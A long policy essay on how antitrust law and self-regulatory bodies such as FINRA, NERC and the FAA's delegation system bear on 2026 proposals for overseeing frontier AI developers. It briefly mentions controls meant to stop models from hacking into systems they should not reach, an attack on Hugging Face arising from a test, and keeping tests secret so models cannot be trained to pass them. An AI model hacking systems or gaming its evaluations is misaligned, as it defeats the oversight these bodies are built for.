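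The steel companies had followed the association's rules. They argued that because so many governments copied the code, the law let them campaign together against a rival's product, as it lets companies lobby a legislature together. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The association was a private group, some of its members had a financial reason to keep a product out, and their conduct was not lawful simply because the association's rules failed to prevent it. Open membership is therefore a weak protection if any company can buy votes by paying membership fees.

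### What antitrust law permits

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any agreement restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable ones. The law firm Holland & Knight describes two ways courts decide which agreements are unreasonable. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are so likely to do harm that courts treat them as illegal per se, without considering any justification. For most others, courts use the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A court using this rule would probably allow rival carmakers to develop a common crash test, because the test would help buyers compare cars and leave each company free to design its own cars.

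A company will struggle to defend a joint safety standard in court by arguing that the public would be safer with less competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public. A company can still argue that a joint standard makes competition work better.

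Congress has given joint research some protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law about joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. It does three main things for companies that do research together:

- Courts must judge the research under the rule of reason and cannot treat it as illegal per se.
- If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff gets only its actual losses. The usual award is three times as much, so a $10 million loss would cost the companies $10 million instead of $30 million, plus legal costs.
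- A plaintiff that brings a frivolous case may have to pay the companies' legal fees.

None of this exempts anyone from antitrust law, and the protection leaves out some activities, such as exchanging prices or sales figures that the research does not require. It generally does not cover an agreement that limits what other research a member may do on its own, unless the limit is needed to protect confidential information. A joint programme to test AI models could qualify for the protection, but a promise to stop developing more capable models probably could not.

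In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards organisations. To qualify, an organisation must have open and balanced procedures, seek consensus and allow appeals. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies on its committees. If the events in Hydrolevel happened today, ASME might be able to limit its damages, but McDonnell & Miller could not. A body that only AI developers can join would struggle to meet the openness and balance requirements, though its members could still register a joint research project.

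### The 2026 dispute over AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on frontier AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call the same day. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one reason. According to Holland & Knight, he wants companies to start by giving independent evaluators lasting access to their internal systems, as banks give federal supervisors. Anthropic said it would do this without waiting for the others.

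Amodei's next step would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate. They might agree to stop developing a model with a particular dangerous ability until it passes certain tests, or to limit the computing power they use for training. Amodei admitted that some of this was "legally challenging" and suggested that government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. He also wants coordination with non-democratic countries in the long run.

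Four current and former antitrust officials quoted by Mondaq were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use it to keep competitors out. Lina Khan, a former chair, said that existing law already covers dangerous products and has no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought the existing framework could accommodate coordination on safety, and offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety and security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request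 for an exemption "a ruse".

Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations agree on this. But even if they are right about the law, uncertainty about it has already made the Frontier Model Forum's members careful about discussing copied models. Company lawyers have to consider private lawsuits as well as the government's intentions.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy as a possible model. In it, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software. A competitor can use a signature to recognise an attack, but can't learn anything from it about prices, customers or business plans. The agencies could issue a similar policy on sharing jailbreaks, incident reports and test methods.

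Guidance of this kind describes only what the agencies intend to do. It might influence a judge, but it cannot stop a state or a private company from suing. A company that wants a more specific answer can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently expects to object. Only Congress can create a new exemption, and the bill introduced in July would exempt only a narrow set of activities.

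Forms of cooperation carry very different risks. The ratings below are rough, since a court would look at the details of each agreement.

| What the companies agree to do | What each still decides for itself | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | How to fix it, and everything else about its products | Low |
| Develop a common test for dangerous abilities | Whether to use the test and what to do about the result | Low, if outsiders can use it too |
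| Require certain safeguards once a model reaches a set score | How to build the safeguards | Uncertain |
| Delay releases or limit training | Little about the pace of its main product | High |

An agreement to slow down takes an important decision away from each company, unlike a shared test, which gives it better information for making its own decisions. Capability is also much of what frontier AI companies sell. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreed slowdown as a restriction on output, and so condemn it whatever the companies' motives. Each company may still slow down by itself, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face.

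Antitrust law arguably gets this wrong for AI. The carmakers allegedly agreed to delay a safety device, while AI companies would be delaying a product that might be dangerous. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. If no government will set a limit, an agreement between the companies could be the only way to get one.

But a slowdown would save each company the cost of its next training run and give it longer to earn money from its existing models. Companies might therefore agree to one for reasons that have little to do with safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Developers that had not signed, including those in China, could carry on, reducing both the profit from collusion and the safety benefit. It would be better for a government to set the limit, after hearing from customers and smaller developers as well as the leading companies. The companies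 can lawfully ask for such a rule and would not need a private agreement to obey it.

### Signs of collusion

Mondaq advises companies to define any joint project narrowly, leave each member free to make its own decisions and consider whom the project might shut out. Outsiders can judge a joint safety body on much the same points, even without access to its meetings.

The first questions are who is excluded and whether they lose business as a result. A group that shares working jailbreaks has good reason to limit its membership, but much less reason to deny outsiders access to a standard that customers or governments will expect them to meet. Any company could use the chemical industry's method for sizing emergency vents once the members had released it. By contrast, a new developer could lose customers if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic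 are designing, adopted tests that only the largest companies could afford. Inviting everyone isn't enough if large companies can send many more people than anyone else, a concern campaigners have raised about the European committee that writes AI standards.

Publication is harder to judge, because a body may have good reasons for keeping some results secret. The tobacco committee's grant holders published many papers, but a list of the projects the committee rejected and those the lawyers chose would have revealed more. An AI body could publish its reasons for rejecting research proposals, the objections of members who lost a vote, and results that embarrassed its funders, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. If after several years it had published nothing that any member would have preferred to keep secret, outsiders would have reason to be suspicious.

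The most useful test of a joint body is probably whether a member may move faster than the others on safety. A member should be able to add a safeguard, hold back a model or warn a regulator without asking its competitors first. A minimum standard allows this, and so does the Frontier Model Forum's agreement that a company may use a rival's warning to improve its own safeguards. The carmakers' rule prevented it, because nobody could offer a device without everyone's consent. A pacing agreement could pass this test and still break antitrust law, since it would limit how fast companies develop capabilities. But if it also stopped a company from announcing that its own test results justified a longer delay, it would protect the other members from an unfavorable comparison.

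## Self-regulatory organisations with and without a government supervisor

Companies that agree on a safety rule still need a way to enforce it against any company that would rather not follow it. Competitors have few lawful ways to force each other to comply, but a government can make a private body's rules binding and give one of its own agencies final authority. American brokers and electricity companies have been regulated this way for years, and in the summer of 2026 it seemed that frontier AI companies might be too. The plan then stalled in the White House, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now designing a body without a government supervisor.

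### How a supervised SRO works

In 1938 Congress let brokers form associations to police themselves, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then four years old, could not inspect thousands of small firms. William O. Douglas, the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. FINRA, formed by a merger in 2007, is the successor to the first of these associations.

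The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the high-voltage grid. It writes rules on matters such as training control-room staff and trimming trees near power lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it in the United States.

| | FINRA | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nearly every broker that deals with the public, and each must join | Every owner, operator and user of the high-voltage grid, member or not |
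| Money | Fees from member firms | A charge on utilities, based on the electricity they deliver |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Independent trustees and the chief executive |
| New rules | FINRA drafts, the SEC approves | The industry drafts and votes, the trustees adopt, FERC approves |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment to investors, suspension, expulsion | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation |
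| Appeal | A FINRA council, then the SEC, then a federal court | NERC, then FERC, then a federal court |

The SEC can rewrite a FINRA rule, though it rarely does, whereas FERC can only approve a NERC standard or send it back. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that FERC can also order NERC to propose a standard on a given subject, but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate.

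Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts don't let Congress hand government power to a private body unless an agency stays in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A self-regulatory body for AI that wanted to keep a model off the market might face the same objection, so its supervisor would need to be able to review such decisions quickly.

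### NERC before and after it had a supervisor

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is unusually good evidence because it has operated both with and without a government supervisor. Utilities founded it in 1968, after a large blackout, and for almost 40 years they could ignore its rules without penalty. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their alarm software had failed. The outage spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found several breaches of NERC's voluntary rules and recommended making the rules compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007.

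Outages caused by trees growing into the biggest power lines have since become rare. The law can't be the only reason, because the blackout must have frightened utilities into trimming more trees anyway. But FirstEnergy had known the rules before the blackout, and that had not been enough to prevent it.

Having a supervisor didn't always make NERC act. In February 2011 power stations in Texas froze, and the state had rolling blackouts. Staff at FERC and NERC recommended protecting the equipment against cold, but NERC published only a voluntary guideline. Ten years later power stations froze again. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and over 200 died in the storm. Binding rules on preparing power stations for winter took effect only in 2023.

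NERC can also work fast. After gunmen attacked a Californian substation in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and it delivered one in about 11 weeks. A rule on guarding a limited number of critical substations may have been easier to agree on than one on weatherproofing power stations across the country. But FERC had also set a deadline, which it did not do after the 2011 freeze.

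### FINRA's failures

Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor heard from at least five sources that the Texas financier Allen Stanford might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. Its staff doubted that they had authority over the certificates, which came from a bank in Antigua, and the fraud continued until 2009. The SEC did no better, even though its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997. Adding a government supervisor to a self-regulator helps little if both decide that a problem is someone else's responsibility.

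Other critics say FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, who thinks the fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. The consulting firm SLCG, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

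A majority of public governors gives limited protection against industry control. FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors, so if the industry governors vote together, they need only two public votes to win.

FINRA also differs from the proposed AI bodies in what it checks. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian account of the White House debate, notes that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products. It mostly polices how brokers treat their customers. An AI body would judge the product itself before release, which is closer to what aviation regulators do.

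### The Boeing 737 MAX

The American aviation regulator, the FAA, has all the legal power that an SRO lacks. Nobody can sell an aircraft to American airlines unless the FAA certifies it. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

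The aircraft had new software that pushed its nose down if a sensor showed that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. During development, Boeing made it about four times as powerful as in the original design. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of this increase and agreed to leave the software out of the manual. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived those staff.

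In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

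The Boeing employees who worked for the FAA were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who gets the role and forbade managers to interfere with those employees.

Defenders of delegation note that the FAA had used it for decades while flying became far safer, and that an official committee concluded in 2020 that the system was sound overall. Without it, the FAA would have had to hire thousands of engineers, most of them from the manufacturers. But an agency that delegates needs enough experts of its own to notice when companies tell it too little. An AI regulator with the $10 million a year that the US government gives its testing centre, CAISI, would be in a weaker position than the FAA was.

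### Five designs for frontier AI

All five designs appeared in June and July 2026, around the time of two improvised government interventions. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

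On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. At first, developers would voluntarily share each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown that its tests were "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would write them with the developers at first, and later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

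The essay doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for a precise plan for moving from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one. Without such a plan, a company that disliked the second stage could argue for years that the tests weren't ready, and the argument would often have some merit, because passing a test proves little about a frontier model. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before release and still comply with the scheme.

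Three weeks earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. The initial threshold for a frontier model would be 10²⁶ calculations in training, until a better threshold, based on what a model can do, replaced it.

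The FARO would start with yearly procedural audits, in which an outside firm would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Before each major release, the developer would also declare that it had followed the framework. Audits against common standards would come later. Companies could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, and only the FARO would see the final version.

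This has the same weakness that Responsible Care had in the chemical industry, because a company that promises little can keep all its promises. It is also unclear how binding the audits would be. The white paper compares the FARO to bodies that enforce rules on their members, but Google's own summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits voluntary. Tech Policy Press objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules.

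Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency instead. Under his June proposal, qualified third parties would have to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. According to The Decoder, the agency could block a model or pull one already in use. Anthropic (2026) adds that developers would have to show how they had reduced each risk and publish their findings. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own position. The rules may have that effect, since Anthropic can afford the tests more easily than a start-up can, but that motive wouldn't make the tests useless.

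Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law graduate who has worked at technology start-ups and in the White House budget office, first proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April. His July article contains the most detailed of the five designs, and most of it concerns who controls whom.

- *The board.* Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so that no firm owned a seat. A new independent governor would need a majority of both groups.
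- *The supervisor.* Thomas would build it out of the part of CAISI that tests models, and keep it in the Commerce Department. It would approve rules and the budget, decide which developers are covered, and hear appeals.
- *Rules.* The supervisor could ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. This joins FERC's power to order a standard to the SEC's power to impose one.
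- *Enforcement.* Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, including deployment only inside the company. Inspectors would audit data selection, training and monitoring, and would be separate from the staff who design the tests.
- *Money.* A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for it all, within limits set by law.

Thomas intends the levy to stop any one developer from controlling the funding. It would help less than he hopes, because three of the largest sellers of computing power, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop frontier models. His rule that industry must approve governors would keep out people whom the companies consider ignorant, but it would also let five of ten industry governors block a candidate for being too strict.

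**Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.** Nguyen and colleagues think that board seats have never delivered independence on their own. They compare industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Their answer is to split the work three ways and fund each part separately:

1. One group would write the specifications, meaning what "safe" and "tested" should mean, without any money from AI companies.
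2. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.
3. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. For example, RAND could bring its experience of classified research and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

Multi-year agreements would commit each company to provide funding and model access together, including access to unreleased models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This would address the problem METR faced at OpenAI, where the company decided how much the investigators saw. It is less clear who would pay for the first group. Some of the largest private donors to AI safety have held shares in AI companies, so governments are the main remaining source of funding. Three organisations would also need to agree before anything changed.

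| Design | Who is in charge | Who tests or audits | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | The body, with government laboratories for national security | Not at first |
| Google | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Outside audit firms | Unclear |
| Amodei | Federal agency | Qualified third parties | Yes |
| Thomas | SRO, with a supervisor in the Commerce Department | The SRO's own staff | Yes |
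| Nguyen and colleagues | Three separately funded groups | Public-interest institutions | Left open |

### How the supervised plan stalled

In May, Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to shelve an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful models. The order the president signed in June made pre-release review voluntary.

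Hassabis's essay revived the idea of a self-regulatory organisation with a government supervisor. Within days Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style body under the SEC. Even Sacks saw merit in it, because he preferred it to direct regulation. In mid-August officials showed the plan to the president and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

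Zuckerberg spoke to President Trump in the week of 17 August. Accounts of the call differ. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says that Zuckerberg reportedly advised against the plan. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) says that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the people Trump appointed should share his light-touch approach.

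*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two options were left by early September, the FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like the one American film studios run. Neither was a public agency. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration.

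### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves before it took any further part, and the companies went ahead without it. The Information reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. The authority was still only a plan in early December.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that report, lists the Authority's intended functions. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for testing, but nobody had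 settled how CAISI and the Authority would divide the work.

The people under discussion for chief executive or chair came from both parties and included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reports that some people on the list had not heard from anyone. If Barnes took the post, METR would need to keep some distance from the Authority, because it could hardly judge the companies' safety claims independently while its head advised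 their joint body.

Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold set by the Authority. So three companies would set the criteria for which of their competitors need testing. Some people in the industry worry that this will become a barrier to entry, particularly for open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

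Meta objects to more than the threshold. It holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and that no single body, public or private, should govern AI. In a manifesto published on 10 August, summarised in The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*, Zuckerberg argues that the real danger is a few companies controlling superintelligent AI. He also thought a fixed 30-day review was too long and suggested that developers share unfinished versions of a model with the government during training. That could let the government see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, though a tester would still have to check the finished version.

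Meta would also gain commercially from fewer rules on open-weight models, but its worry about concentrated power is reasonable. Its alternative works badly when one company creates a risk that others bear. Making its own products safe would not have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's carelessness during a test.

Enforcement is the largest gap in the plan. No one has said what would happen to a member that broke a rule. INPO could make nuclear operators comply because an insurer and a federal regulator backed it, and NERC could not make FirstEnergy trim its trees until a federal regulator backed it too. The Authority might find substitutes. Large customers could refuse to buy models without its certificate, or insurers could charge more, but members could still leave.

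### The White House Accord

Five days after the news of the Authority, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed joint standards, could sign because the Accord left each company to police itself.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the single page as four layers of control:

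1. Internal controls that monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from both the team and the auditor.

The arrangement resembles the auditing of large companies' accounts, except that financial auditors follow common accounting rules and a federally supervised board inspects them. Congress created that board in 2002, after auditors whom companies chose and paid had approved false accounts at Enron and elsewhere. Signatories of the Accord also choose and pay their auditors, but nobody inspects those auditors. The Standards Authority could provide some of this oversight if it does accredit auditors.

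The Accord suggests only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, claims that Zuckerberg drafted it and objects that airlines don't get to certify their own planes. He also complains that it has no penalties and no timetable. The deadlines the companies accepted in December partly answer the complaint about the timetable. Reuters reports that the internal team and the auditor are both due by 31 December 2026, and that the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so an auditor who starts on time will work without them for the first month.

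Signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, so the companies' lawyers will probably want them to be cautious in those meetings.

### Bills for a public regulator

Only Congress can create a regulator with lasting powers over private developers. Several bills besides the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government some of those powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, and those that refused could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

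The FRONTIER Act is closer to the Accord. Crowell & Moring say it includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions another bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

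### Comparing a public agency, a supervised SRO and a private body

An SRO can pay the salaries that AI experts command, which Thomas argues Congress never lets civil servants earn. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year, and ten such engineers would use up CAISI's entire budget. But the British government's better-funded institute has found serious weaknesses in leading models. A public body can therefore have the expertise if its government decides to pay for it, which the American government has so far not done.

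A private body could start within weeks, whereas a new agency needs a law, a budget and staff, and could take years. A supervised SRO falls between the two in speed, partly because its supervisor has to approve its rules. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a FINRA rule but can extend this to about eight months. A frontier developer may replace its leading model twice in that time. The supervisor could perhaps approve a general duty to pass the current tests and let the SRO update the tests, though a court might object if the tests became the rule in practice.

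**Independence.** Thomas argues that private bodies are better protected from political interference. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but not the board of a non-profit SRO. CAISI's recent history supports him. Kahn recounts that the administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. But an SRO gains this independence by relying more on its members. FINRA has over 3,000 members, so no single firm matters much to it. A body funded equally by five firms would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

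A public agency can demand access to a model, its training records and interviews with staff if the law gives it that power. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) can require its members to provide access, and can make membership a condition of doing business. The planned Authority could require access in its contracts, but a member with something to hide could leave when access mattered most.

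Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection ever produced a national security secret, whereas a body that tests every frontier model before release would produce them regularly and become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. They propose sorting the body's findings into public ratings, results for the developer alone, and classified details, and settling these categories before the first classified finding. A government agency can already handle classified material, but a private body can't get security clearances for its staff unless an agency sponsors them, so the Authority would need government help with the tests that matter most to the government.

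**Legitimacy abroad.** Google hopes that other countries would automatically accept a model that its FARO had verified. Aviation regulators used to rely on each other in much this way. But after the second 737 MAX crash, China, the European Union and many others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European officials later insisted on checking the redesigned software themselves. Trust broke down even between experienced public agencies, so foreign governments will not easily trust a new body funded by American companies. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments from the start. According to Axios, Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

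BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, France and four other countries have already signed a "Paris call" with ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to some independent testing and to common technical standards. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore be subject to two sets of common standards, one that Google helped write and the Paris call's, which Google has not accepted.
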